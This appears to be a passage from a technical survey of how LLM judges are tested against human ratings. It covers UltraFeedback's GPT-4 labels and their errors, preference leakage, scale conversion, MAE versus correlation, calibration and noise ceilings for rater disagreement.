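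Cui and colleagues also compared overall results, using the pairs from the three chatbot tests on which at least two students agreed. They asked how often their own model beat its competitor. The averages look reassuring, with a win rate of 67.3% according to GPT-4 and 64.3% according to the students. The separate tests agree less well:

| Test | Wins according to GPT-4 | Wins according to the students |
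|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 83.9% | 78.5% |
| Evol-Instruct | 57.1% | 68.1% |
| UltraChat | 61.0% | 46.3% |

GPT-4's scores were 11 points lower than the students' on Evol-Instruct and nearly 15 points higher on UltraChat, so the differences mostly cancel in the average. UltraFeedback describes the two sets of results as mostly consistent, which overstates the agreement on these two datasets.

They found the clearest difference on coding, mathematics and logic, where GPT-4 gave their model fewer ties and more losses than the students did. They then had an expert work out the correct answer to each question, and the resulting wins, ties and losses closely matched the students'. GPT-4's scores are probably least trustworthy on such tasks, where a fluent answer can still be wrong.

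### Why matching UltraFeedback means resembling GPT-4

A judge can agree with GPT-4 because both give good answers high scores, or because both have the same biases. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that language models can favour certain lengths, styles and positions. A judge that shares GPT-4's biases will agree with it more often without judging answers any better.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose GPT-4's score is the sum of an answer's true quality (variance 1), a bias toward a certain style (variance 0.5) and random error (variance 0.5). Judge A's score has the same three parts, and its style bias is identical to GPT-4's. Judge B's score has only true quality and random error, with the same variances. True quality, the style bias and each scorer's random error are independent of one another.

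| | Correlation with GPT-4's scores | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A, same taste as GPT-4 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Judge B, no taste in style | 0.58 | 0.82 |

Judge B is the better judge, but a test on GPT-4's scores would rank it well below judge A. Human ratings can cause the same misranking if the raters share a bias with the judge. It is more likely with UltraFeedback because GPT-4 is itself a language model, trained on much the same kind of text as the judges being tested.

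One of Cui and colleagues' examples suggests that GPT-4 rewarded detail. A user asked for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D supplements. GPT-4's own answer recommended taking them with a meal containing healthy fats and mentioned that mornings might be better for sleep. GPT-4 gave this answer 4 out of 5 for instruction following because it "could provide more detail". It gave 5 to two longer answers, one of them a numbered list with a greeting and two reminders to consult a professional. Plenty of people would prefer the shorter answer to such a simple question. The example also shows that GPT-4 did not always give its own answer the highest score.

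Another instruction was to describe "your personal experience" of being on stage. MPT-30B, an open model, invented a vivid performance and got a 5. WizardLM-7B first explained that an AI has no such experience, then gave a general description, and got a 3. The first answer is better as creative writing and the second is more candid, so a judge could reasonably prefer either.

*Helpful or Safe?* (2026) tests whether UltraFeedback's labels reflect one particular set of values. It rescored 500 random pairs from a version of the dataset that matches each chosen answer with a rejected one. Two general reward models picked the chosen answer in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, while a scorer trained to assess safety picked it in only 45.2%. The paper takes this as a sign that the labels favour helpfulness over safety. The evidence for a trade-off is weak, because 45.2% is only slightly below the 50% expected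 from guessing. Cui and colleagues also included no conversations specifically about safety, so both answers in many pairs may have been equally harmless. The result does show that a judge's agreement with UltraFeedback is almost no evidence of how well it recognises unsafe answers.

#### Preference leakage

Developers often train models on text that GPT-4 wrote, which can also make those models resemble GPT-4. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a closely related problem, in which a judge scores a "student" model's answers too highly because the judge is related to the model that generated the student's training data. The judge and the generator may be the same model, belong to the same family, or be linked by inheritance, meaning that one was developed from the other or trained on its output.

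The researchers sampled 30,000 of UltraFeedback's instructions and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write a new set of answers. They trained one copy of Mistral-7B and one copy of Qwen-2.5-14B on each set. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the trained models' answers in pairs on two chatbot tests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

For judges A and B, let $w_{AA}$ be the win rate that judge A gives the student trained on A's answers, and $w_{AB}$ the win rate that judge B gives the same student. Define $w_{BB}$ and $w_{BA}$ in the same way for the other student. The preference leakage score then simplifies to

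$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{AA}-w_{AB}}{w_{AA}+w_{AB}}+\frac{w_{BB}-w_{BA}}{w_{BB}+w_{BA}}\right)$$

If each student wins 64% of comparisons according to its own judge and 36% according to the other, the score is 28%. It is zero if the two judges give the students the same win rates. These are the averages over the two tests:

| Judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
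| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The first two rows show a large bias. The third shows almost none, which may mean that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 both graded fairly, or that they both favour the same students. The score measures only how far two judges differ, so it can't detect a preference they share.

Li and colleagues found the strongest bias with the smallest student models. They suspect that small models mainly learn features that recur throughout the data, such as formatting, and that the related judge recognises these features. When they replaced part of the training data with text from people or from other models, the bias shrank roughly in line with the amount replaced.

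In a test on UltraFeedback, the judge is instead the model being graded, and GPT-4's scores are the target. The experiment doesn't cover this case directly, but the same mechanism should apply. A judge trained on GPT-4's output has probably picked up some of GPT-4's preferences, which would raise its agreement with GPT-4's scores.

*Helpful or Safe?* offers some evidence that the effect is not always large. Of its two general reward models, only ArmoRM was trained on UltraFeedback data. It matched the labels just 1.6 points more often than Skywork-Reward-V2, a difference well within the margin of error for 500 pairs. Anyone who tests a judge on UltraFeedback should still report which of the judge's training data came from GPT-4 or related models, as far as the developer discloses it.

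### Errors in the release

Some of UltraFeedback's scores misrepresent GPT-4's opinion. Argilla, a company that makes tools for checking training data, sorted the answers by `overall_score` and read those at the top. Some had the maximum score of 10 next to a highly negative critique. Argilla first found hundreds of these cases and later put the number at about 2,000. It reported the bug to the dataset's makers, according to its *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*.

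The makers corrected the release in December 2023, because many of the suspicious 10s should have been 1s. They reset the score to 1 where the aspect ratings averaged 2 or less, kept the 10 where they averaged more than 4, and had the rest graded again. Copies made before that date may still contain the wrong scores. In a test of judges, a 10 that should be a 1 could add 9 points to a good judge's absolute error on that item.

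Argilla avoided the faulty field by using the average of the four aspect ratings to choose the best answer to each instruction, which changed the choice for about half of the instructions. The bug can't be the main reason, because 2,000 bad scores could affect at most about 3% of the instructions. Ties probably explain part of the change, since four answers rated from 1 to 5 often get equal scores. But GPT-4's two ways of grading must also disagree on some instructions. A judge that picks the best of four answers could therefore perform quite differently depending on which field is used as the target.

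Individual aspect ratings can be wrong too. Lee and colleagues looked for suspicious labels by measuring how similar each answer was to GPT-4o's, then comparing these similarities with UltraFeedback's scores. One instruction was to answer briefly who sings "Jim Dandy" in the film *Overboard*, and the correct answer is LaVern Baker.

| Answer | Average of GPT-4's aspect ratings |
|---|---|
| Cher, followed by an unrelated question and answer | 3.25 |
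| Mr. Featherstone, followed by several unrelated questions | 3.00 |
| LaVern Baker | 2.75 |
| Adam Sandler (Confidence: 70%) | 2.50 |

The only correct answer, which also followed the instruction exactly, came third. A judge that ranked it first would lose points for being right.

The example is not typical, because it comes from the 1% of instructions on which the two measures agreed least. Lee and colleagues also trained models on this 1%, once with UltraFeedback's labels and once with preferences based on similarity to GPT-4o's answers. Training on the similarity-based preferences gave better results on six of eight measures, mostly by small margins. This is modest evidence that UltraFeedback's labels for these instructions are unreliable, but it is little help in estimating how common such errors are in the rest of the data.

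UltraFeedback also overlaps with other tests. Cui and colleagues searched their instructions for runs of 13 words shared with the three chatbot tests they used, and removed 48 matches. They did not check other tests thoroughly and advised users to do so. They had also deliberately included questions from TruthfulQA, which many developers use to measure whether a model repeats common falsehoods. After training its model Notus on the data, Argilla learned of the overlap from researchers at AllenAI and warned that the model's TruthfulQA score was probably inaccurate.

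Hugging Face's *preference datasets for dpo*, a collection of training datasets, lists several versions of UltraFeedback that Argilla repaired. One chooses answers by their average aspect rating, and a later one also removes the TruthfulQA questions. These repairs matter most to people who train models, and none of them adds human ratings.

### What the scores are good for

UltraFeedback contains information about what people prefer. Cui and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on only UltraFeedback's aspect ratings and tested it on four datasets of human preferences, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

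| Human preference dataset | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful (conversations with an assistant) | 66.7% |
| OpenAI WebGPT (answers based on web searches) | 65.1% |
| Summarize-from-Feedback | 66.8% |
| Stanford SHP (votes on Reddit answers) | 68.4% |

These results are respectable, given that two labelers in Summarize-from-Feedback agreed only about 72% of the time. They are also stronger evidence than the check with three students, because they cover far more pairs and people chose the answers for reasons unrelated to GPT-4. But they show only that a model can learn something about human preferences from GPT-4's ratings on average, not that a person would give the same rating in any particular case.

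The separate aspect ratings are also useful. When Cui and colleagues combined UltraFeedback with human preference data, aspect ratings gave an accuracy of 65.2% on WebGPT, compared with 62.0% for overall scores. The difference was at most one point on the other three datasets. They suggest that narrower questions give more precise ratings, or that seeing four answers together kept GPT-4's standards steady. Researchers can also use the aspect ratings to check whether a judge agrees with GPT-4 about, for example, truthfulness but not helpfulness.

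UltraFeedback's success as training data is weaker evidence for the quality of its scores than it seems. When the reward model picked the best of 16 answers by UltraLM-13B, an open model, the win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 76.5% to 91.5%. But GPT-4 judged those wins, so the gain partly shows that a model trained on GPT-4's scores can pick answers that GPT-4 prefers.

Argilla's model Notus differs from an earlier model, Zephyr, only in its preference data, where about half of the chosen answers are different. On AlpacaEval, Notus won 91.4% of comparisons and Zephyr won 90.6%. On MT-Bench, another chatbot test, Notus scored 7.30 out of 10 and Zephyr scored 7.34. If changing half of the choices makes so little difference, we can't use good results after training to tell which choices were right.

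The ratings also separate weak answers from strong ones better than they rank the strong ones. In the AIMS Lab's summary of Cui and colleagues' data, GPT-4's answers have the highest average rating, 4.50, barely above the 4.48 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT. Pythia-12B and Falcon-40B are last with 2.60. On MT-Bench, which GPT-4 also grades, the gap between the two GPT models is wider, with GPT-4 at 8.99 and GPT-3.5 Turbo at 7.94. Some of UltraFeedback's weak answers are as easy to spot as ASSET's broken sentences. For example, when asked to translate a sentence from Oriya into Tamil, Falcon-40B repeated the same few words over and over.

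UltraFeedback is a sensible test for a model meant to be a cheap substitute for GPT-4. If a team already grades its chatbot with GPT-4 and wants a small model to do the same job, it needs to know how closely the small model's scores match GPT-4's, and UltraFeedback would measure that.

### Instruction-following datasets with human ratings

Researchers who want to test a judge against people on similar tasks have several alternatives. The oldest is MT-Bench's set of about 3,300 human votes. Voters, most of them graduate students, compared answers by six models to 80 questions, each with a follow-up. Two voters made the same choice 63% of the time with ties included and 81% with ties left out. GPT-4 agreed with voters 66% and 85% of the time, respectively. Because leaving out ties raises agreement by almost 20 points, the 59.7% in Cui and colleagues' check, which counts ties, is best compared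 with the 63% and 66%.

Nvidia's HelpSteer2, from 2024, is closer to UltraFeedback in form. People rated about 20,000 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each answer had at least three raters, and up to five if the first three disagreed. Because verbosity has its own rating, a researcher can check whether a judge's helpfulness grades simply follow length. HelpSteer2's successor, HelpSteer3-Preference, has more than 40,000 pairs of answers, including programming tasks and languages other than English.

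MultiPref, from AllenAI, has about 10,000 pairs. Two crowd workers and two people with relevant expertise compared each pair.

| Dataset | What people judged | Raters per item | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench votes | Pairs of answers | Varies | 63% with ties, 81% without |
| HelpSteer2 | Single answers, 0–4 on five aspects | 3 to 5 | Highest for helpfulness and correctness |
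| HelpSteer3-Preference | Pairs of answers | 3 to 5 | High, after removal of outlying choices |
| MultiPref | Pairs of answers | 4 | Can be calculated from the individual choices |

Raters in HelpSteer3-Preference look more united than they were because Nvidia kept only the three most similar choices for each pair. Roucher's filtering of FeedbackQA had the same effect. MultiPref's release keeps all four choices, so a researcher can measure how often people disagreed.

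MultiPref also includes GPT-4's choice for each pair, which allows a test that UltraFeedback can't support. A researcher can select the pairs on which GPT-4 disagreed with most of the human raters, and check whether the judge agrees with GPT-4 or with the humans.

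## How do scales and averaging change a judge's score?

A judge's reported score depends partly on how researchers turned the ratings into targets. Averaging several raters' scores never raises the judge's mean absolute error (MAE) and usually lowers it. A mismatch between the judge's scale and the raters' scale can raise it.

| Dataset | What the release contains | Common targets |
|---|---|---|
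| ASSET | Fifteen marks from 0 to 100 for each text and aspect | Each mark separately, or the mean of fifteen |
| FeedbackQA | Two or more worded labels for each answer | Labels converted to 1–4, then averaged or filtered |
| Summarize-from-Feedback | Ratings from 1 to 7 on four aspects | The overall rating |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4's ratings from 1 to 5 on four aspects, and an overall score from 1 to 10 | The mean of the four aspects, or the overall score |

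A mean score in ASSET combines fifteen people's ratings of one quality, while one in UltraFeedback combines a single model's ratings of four qualities. In UltraFeedback, an answer rated 1 for truthfulness and 5 for the other three qualities averages 4, the same as an answer rated 4 for all four.

### What even spacing assumes

FeedbackQA's raters chose from four labels, which researchers usually convert to 1, 2, 3 and 4. This assumes that the step from "bad" to "could be improved" is as large as the step from "acceptable" to "excellent". But the labels only establish an order, which other increasing numbers would also preserve.

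Suppose two raters call answer X excellent and bad, and two others call answer Y acceptable and could be improved. The spacing decides which answer has the higher mean:

| Numbers from "bad" to "excellent" | Mean for X | Mean for Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1, 3, 3.5, 4 | 2.5 | 3.25 |
| 1, 1.5, 2, 4 | 2.5 | 1.75 |

The second row suits someone who thinks a bad answer is far worse than any other, and the third suits someone who cares mostly about excellence. FeedbackQA gives no reason to prefer either. A researcher can at least repeat the test with a different spacing and check whether the same judge still does better. Spearman correlation avoids the problem if each target is a single label, because it uses only the order. It doesn't help with averaged labels, because the spacing affects the order of the averages.

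The descriptions attached to a scale's numbers can also change a judge's score. CARE and *VoirDire* both test judges on the 1–7 ratings in Summarize-from-Feedback, but their prompts describe the points differently. In CARE's prompt, 2 is "poor" and 3 is "fair", while in *VoirDire*'s, 3 is "poor" and 4 is "fair". A judge that follows the descriptions closely could therefore grade the same summary differently in the two tests, even though the labeler's rating is the same. For ASSET, both papers use the same prompt, which describes marks from 41 to 60 as "mixed" and marks from 61 to 80 as "good". ASSET's workers saw no such bands and only marked how far they agreed with a statement.

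The numbers can also influence an LLM judge directly. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the written descriptions of a scale but reversed its numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant the worst. They then subtracted the grades from 6 to convert them back. After this conversion, a judge that relied only on the descriptions would give the same grades as before. Because judges don't always repeat their own grades, they also ran the normal scale twice and measured how much further agreement fell after the reversal.

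Kim and colleagues tested seven judges on five benchmarks. In 30 of the 35 combinations, reversing the scale lowered agreement by more than their 2-point threshold. On SummEval's summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same grade 97.7% of the time when it repeated the normal scale, but only 80.8% of the time when the scale was reversed. GPT-5.4 was less consistent on the normal scale (86.2%) but lost only about 4 points after the reversal. Kim and colleagues suggest grading each text in both directions and averaging the results, which takes one extra run and did not reduce agreement with human ratings. For FeedbackQA, a simpler precaution would be to ask the judge for one of the four labels and convert it exactly as the raters' labels were converted.

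### Moving between scales

If the judge and the raters used different numerical scales, someone has to convert one to the other before calculating an MAE. The usual conversion from a scale running from $a$ to $b$ to one running from $c$ to $d$ is

$$x' = c + (x-a)\,\frac{d-c}{b-a}$$

A 5 on a 0–10 scale becomes a 2.5 on a 1–4 scale. Correlation is the same with or without the conversion, so conversion mistakes like the one in Roucher's tutorial are easy to miss. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) has judges grade on a finer scale and then converts the result. Its formula multiplies by the ratio of the two ranges but leaves out $a$ and $c$, the lowest grades on the two scales. A grade of 100 on a 1–100 scale would therefore become about 4.04 on a 1–5 scale instead of 5. This doesn't affect the paper's own results, which depend on which answer has the higher grade, but it would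 add about a point of error in a test that used MAE.

Converting ratings to another scale can be harmless. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, added 1 to every rating in HelpSteer2 to turn its 0–4 scale into a 1–5 scale. Both scales have five points, so the spacing between ratings stayed the same.

FeedbackQA has four labels, but Zhao and colleagues describe its ratings as running from 1 to 5. If they used targets from 1 to 4 and told the judges to grade from 1 to 5, even an ideal judge would have a sizable error. It would spread the four labels evenly over its own scale and grade them 1, 2.33, 3.67 and 5. With equal numbers of each label, its MAE would be

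$$\frac{0+0.33+0.67+1}{4} = 0.5$$

A mismatch like this could account for much of CARE's reported MAE of 0.73 on FeedbackQA. But Zhao and colleagues may instead have rescaled the labels to 1–5, in which case 0.73 is equivalent to 0.55 on the original scale. The description may also be wrong. The prompt printed in the paper has placeholders where the ends of the scale should be, so only the code or the converted targets would settle the question.

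They describe Summarize-from-Feedback as having a 0–7 scale and list helpfulness among its aspects, but their own prompt uses a 1–7 scale and the release has no helpfulness rating. These are probably just slips. The uncertainty about which UltraFeedback score they used matters more, because an MAE of 0.62 is 6% of the range of a 0–10 scale but 16% of the range of a 1–5 scale.

### One judge, four scores

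Here are invented ratings of five answers by three raters, on a scale from 1 to 4, with one judge's grades.

| Answer | Ratings | Mean | Majority | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4, 4, 2 | 3.33 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 1, 1, 3 | 1.67 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 3, 3, 2 | 2.67 | 3 | 3 |
| E | 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 2 | 3 |

The judge's grades never change, but its score does:

| Target | MAE | Pearson correlation |
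|---|---|---|
| Each of the 15 ratings separately | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| The majority rating | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Only answers on which all three agree (A and E) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| The mean rating | 0.40 | 0.86 |

A paper could honestly report any of these figures. The correlation of 1.00 is meaningless because it comes from only two points, which always lie on a straight line. But filtering a small dataset can easily leave too few items to measure correlation. If only one person had rated the answers, the MAE would be 0.60 with the first rater and 0.80 with the third.

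The mean gives the lowest MAE here because the judge's grades for B and C lie between the raters' marks. More generally, if a judge gives a text the grade $x$ and $m$ raters give it the marks $y_1$ to $y_m$, then

$$\left|x-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} y_j\right| \;\le\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left|x-y_j\right|$$

A judge's absolute error against the mean mark is never larger than its average absolute error against the single marks. The two are equal only if the marks don't fall on both sides of the judge's grade. An MAE against single marks therefore can't be compared with an MAE against means, even on the same texts.

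Whether judges are tested against individual marks or their mean can also change which judge scores better. Suppose five workers give a simplification 90, 90, 90, 20 and 10, and one judge grades it 90 while another grades it 60. Against the individual marks, the first judge is off by 30 on average and the second by 36. Against the mean, which is 60, the first is off by 30 and the second is exactly right. The average distance to a set of marks is smallest at their median, so testing on individual marks favors the judge that agrees with the majority, and testing on the mean favors the judge that gives 60, even though no worker chose that grade.

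A majority rating is always one that a rater actually gave, and it needs no assumption about the spacing between points on the scale. But it ignores how far away the outvoted raters were, and two raters who disagree have no majority. FeedbackQA, as Roucher and Zhao and colleagues use it, has two ratings per item, so these have to be averaged or filtered. The mean of two ratings is often a half point, such as 2.5, which a judge restricted to whole numbers can't match.

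### What MAE and correlation reward

Suppose the targets for five summaries on a 1–7 scale are 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5.

| Judge or baseline | Grades | MAE | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always two points too high | 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 2.00 | 1 |
| Constant predictor | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.40 | Undefined |
| Wrong order, narrow range | 4.1, 4, 4, 4, 3.9 | 0.44 | −1 |

A judge that ranks the summaries backwards gets a far better MAE than one that ranks them perfectly but always grades two points too high. A judge can get a good MAE by giving grades near the middle of the targets, especially when most targets are similar. Correlation depends on the order and relative spacing of the grades, not their overall level. Which metric matters more depends on the use. Picking the best of several summaries requires the right order. Rejecting every summary below 4 also requires the right level, and the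 judge that grades two points too high would accept all five.

To compare a judge with a constant predictor, a researcher can calculate the share of the constant's error that the judge removes:

$$1-\frac{\text{MAE of the judge}}{\text{MAE of the constant}}$$

This score is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that does no better than always guessing one constant rating, and negative for one that does worse. The fairest constant is the median of the ratings in a separate part of the data.

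The main results for CARE and *VoirDire* don't include a constant predictor, which could be competitive on ASSET. CARE's MAE there is 27.6 points and *VoirDire*'s is 26.9. Always answering 50 would have an MAE of 25 if the workers' marks were spread evenly from 0 to 100. They probably aren't, so the constant's actual error could be larger or smaller, but it is easy to calculate from the public file.

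#### Calibration changes the level, not the order

Some of the error in a raw MAE is easy to remove. Calibration adjusts a judge's grades to match human ratings, using a small set of items that people have rated. Subasic and colleagues recommend quantile matching, which replaces a grade with the human rating that has the same share of items at or below it. If a judge gives 4 or less to 40% of answers and people give 3 or less to 40%, the judge's 4s become 3s. With $F_J$ and $F_H$ for these shares in the judge's and the people's ratings, the new grade is

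$$g(x) = F_H^{-1}\big(F_J(x)\big)$$

Subasic and colleagues tested 17 calibration methods with GPT-5 and three other judges on five datasets, including SummEval and HelpSteer2. Quantile matching cut the median MAE by 31%, to 0.53 points on a five-point scale. But calibration didn't make the judges any better at telling good answers from bad ones, since the median Spearman correlation with human ratings across the methods was 0.494 both before and after. This is expected for quantile matching, which never reverses the order of two grades.

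Calibration also shrank the differences between judges. Before it, the small open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b had an MAE about 0.14 points higher than GPT-5's. Afterwards, the gap averaged 0.02 across the methods. Much of GPT-5's apparent advantage came from using the scale more as people do. Calibrating on 200 rated examples gave results close to those from all the available data, but those examples can't also serve as test items.

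Zhao and colleagues use MAE to compare judge methods on their scored datasets, but a method could lower its MAE simply by moving its grades closer to the typical target score, without measuring quality any better. Reporting a rank correlation as well would help show which had happened. Subasic and colleagues also compare the whole distribution of grades with that of the human ratings, which reveals when a method has lowered its MAE by pulling its grades toward the average.

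Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025) use regression in *Quantitative LLM Judges* to predict the human score from both the judge's grade and its written evaluation. Unlike quantile matching, their method can separate two answers with the same grade if the judge wrote different things about them.

### Ties and coarse scales

A judge that grades from 1 to 5 often gives two answers the same grade. If the target is a pairwise preference, the researcher has to decide how to score these ties. Suppose a judge gives different grades in 60 of 100 pairs and favors the right answer in 45 of them. Its accuracy is 45% if the 40 ties count as wrong, 65% if each counts as half, and 75% if the researcher drops them. Zhao and colleagues avoid this choice by forbidding ties in their preference prompt, which forces the judge to guess when it finds no difference.

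Wang and colleagues argue that coarse scales discard information from the judge. A language model assigns a probability to each possible grade, but evaluators normally keep only the chosen grade. Suppose the model gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. Both usually get a 4, but their expected grades are 4.4 and 3.6. When Wang and colleagues combined expected grades with a 100-point scale, using Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the share of pairs in which its grades contradicted its own pairwise choices fell from 23.3% to 14.9%.

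Part of the gain comes from how Wang and colleagues define a contradiction. They count one whenever the judge gives two answers equal grades but prefers one of them in a direct comparison, so any method that breaks ties will remove some contradictions, even if it breaks them at random. Still, expected grades are a natural choice when the targets are means, because they can fall between whole numbers.

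### Why mixing aspects can raise a correlation

ASSET's ratings cover meaning, fluency and simplicity. A single correlation over all of them may mostly measure whether the judge, like the human raters, gives one aspect higher marks than another.

In this invented example, the judge can't tell good texts from bad ones on either aspect:

| Aspect | Targets | Judge's grades | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
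| Fluency | 80, 80, 90, 90 | 80, 90, 80, 90 | 0 |
| Simplicity | 40, 40, 50, 50 | 40, 50, 40, 50 | 0 |
| Both together | All eight | All eight | 0.94 |

The combined correlation is high only because both the raters and the judge give fluency about 40 points more than simplicity. Such a gap is realistic, since the recent simplifications in Maddela and colleagues' dataset also got higher marks for fluency than for simplicity. Mixing datasets has the same effect, especially if one uses a 0–100 scale and the other a 1–5 scale. Mixing can also lower a correlation, for example when a judge is generous on the aspect that people rate harshly. The remedy in each case is to calculate a separate correlation for each aspect and report all of them or their average.

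### Did the tests on ASSET average the marks?

*VoirDire* reports using 4,500 rating rows from ASSET, one for each worker's rating, so its targets must be individual ratings rather than averages. Zhao and colleagues don't give a row count, but they almost certainly used individual ratings too, because both papers report the same MAE for CARE on ASSET (27.629). Both papers call the target field `human_rating`, while the Hugging Face release calls it `rating`, which suggests that the researchers worked from a processed copy.

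In the ASSET tests, a judge sees the same original, simplification and aspect fifteen times and has to match fifteen different marks. *VoirDire*'s results for SummEval use the mean of the experts' ratings, so its table mixes individual marks with averages. ASSET's large error comes partly from the use of individual marks and partly from its 100-point scale.

Using single marks also affects how *VoirDire* divides the data. The method tries rewrites of the texts, such as shorter or differently formatted versions, to see which superficial changes sway the judges. It chooses the rewrites and other settings using a validation set, which is a random 10% of the rows. Each text has fifteen rows per aspect, and the chance that at least one of them lands in the validation set is $1-0.9^{15}$, or about 79%. Most of the texts used for testing have therefore already influenced the settings through another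 worker's mark. The harm is probably small because the method has few settings to tune, but dividing the data by text would avoid the overlap.

The reported uncertainty has the same weakness. *VoirDire* reports an MAE of 26.93 on ASSET, with a standard deviation of 0.34 over five random splits of the rows. All five contain nearly the same 100 simplifications, so the standard deviation is weak evidence of how the method would do on 100 others.

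## How well could a perfect judge score when raters disagree?

On FeedbackQA, a perfect judge, one that rated every answer at its true quality, would correlate at about 0.75 with one rater and 0.85 with the average of two. On the preferences in Summarize-from-Feedback, it would agree with a labeler about 84% of the time. Each of these figures is a noise ceiling, the score a perfect judge would get given the random error in the ratings. Researchers can estimate this ceiling from how closely raters agree, but the estimate depends on assumptions that sometimes fail.

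### The ceiling for a correlation

Suppose that rater $j$'s rating of an item is the item's true quality plus an error, $X_j = T + E_j$. The errors average zero, vary equally for all raters and items, and are independent of the true quality and of each other. Two raters then have nothing in common except $T$, so their ratings correlate at

$$r = \frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(T)+\text{Var}(E)}$$

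In other words, $r$ is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from true quality. A perfect judge's grade is $T$ itself, with no error, so its correlation with one rater is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(T)}\,\sqrt{\text{Var}(T)+\text{Var}(E)}} = \sqrt{r}$$

Averaging $k$ raters divides the variance of the error by $k$, which raises the ceiling to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(T)+\text{Var}(E)/k}} = \sqrt{\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}}$$

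FeedbackQA's two raters correlate at 0.563, so a perfect judge could correlate at most $\sqrt{0.563} \approx 0.75$ with one rater and $\sqrt{1.126/1.563} \approx 0.85$ with the mean of two. The true correlation between the raters could be from about 0.53 to 0.59, which would put the maximum correlation with the mean between 0.83 and 0.86.

Roucher's judge reached 0.843 on FeedbackQA, just below this ceiling, but Roucher's filtered targets have a higher ceiling because they contain less error.

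*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) applied the same formulas to SummEval. The table adds ASSET, using the rough estimate of 0.43 for the correlation between two workers' simplicity ratings.

| Ratings | Correlation between two raters | Ceiling against one rater | Ceiling against the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeedbackQA | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.85 (two raters) |
| ASSET, simplicity | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.96 (fifteen raters) |
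| SummEval experts, coherence | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.89 (three raters) |
| SummEval experts, consistency | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 (three raters) |

ASSET's workers agree less than FeedbackQA's, but averaging fifteen workers' ratings removes most of the error. In ASSET, a judge with a correlation of 0.60 would be close to the limit against single ratings but far below it against the means. The limit against raw single ratings is probably lower, because the estimate of 0.43 comes from ratings that the researchers had adjusted for each worker's strictness.

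Rater disagreement puts a floor under a judge's mean absolute error (MAE). If errors follow a normal distribution and two raters differ by $D$ points on average, a perfect judge's MAE is $D/\sqrt{2}$ against one rater and $D/\sqrt{2k}$ against the mean of $k$ raters. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports that SummEval's experts differ by 0.51 points on average, so a perfect judge would be off by about 0.36 points against one expert and 0.21 against the mean of three. These floors are approximate because the experts gave whole-number scores. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) derives similar limits for correlation and squared error, and points out that an automatic measure near these limits has little room for real improvement, even if its error is well above zero.

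### The ceiling for preferences

With two summaries to choose from, suppose that one is truly better and that each labeler picks it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two labelers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

For Summarize-from-Feedback, the best estimate of how often a labeler agreed with a researcher is 73%. If each independently picked the better summary with the same probability $p$, then $p = (1+\sqrt{0.46})/2 \approx 0.84$. A perfect judge always picks the better summary, so it would match one labeler about 84% of the time and the majority of three labelers about 93% of the time. The second figure is higher because the majority is wrong only when at least two labelers are.

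Summarize-from-Feedback provides data to check this model. Single labelers agreed with each other, and with the researchers, 72% of the time. From that figure, the model predicts that the majority of three labelers would agree with a researcher about 78% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues observed 77%, so independent errors seem to describe most of the disagreement fairly well.

### Why a judge that beats human agreement may still be worse than people

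Papers often compare a judge's agreement with people to the agreement between two people. This comparison favours the judge when its target combines several ratings. Suppose a judge's correlation with the mean of FeedbackQA's two ratings is 0.60, which is higher than the 0.563 between the raters. Dividing 0.60 by the ceiling of 0.85 gives an estimated correlation with true quality of about 0.71. A single rater's is 0.75, so the judge would be less accurate than one rater. To equal a rater, it would need a correlation of about 0.64 with the mean.

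*Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example from MNLI, a dataset in which five people decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each item, the researchers compared the majority label from 20 Claude 3 Sonnet labels with the human majority.

| MNLI items | Share of items | Alpha between people | Alpha, judge and human majority |
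|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Less agreement | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

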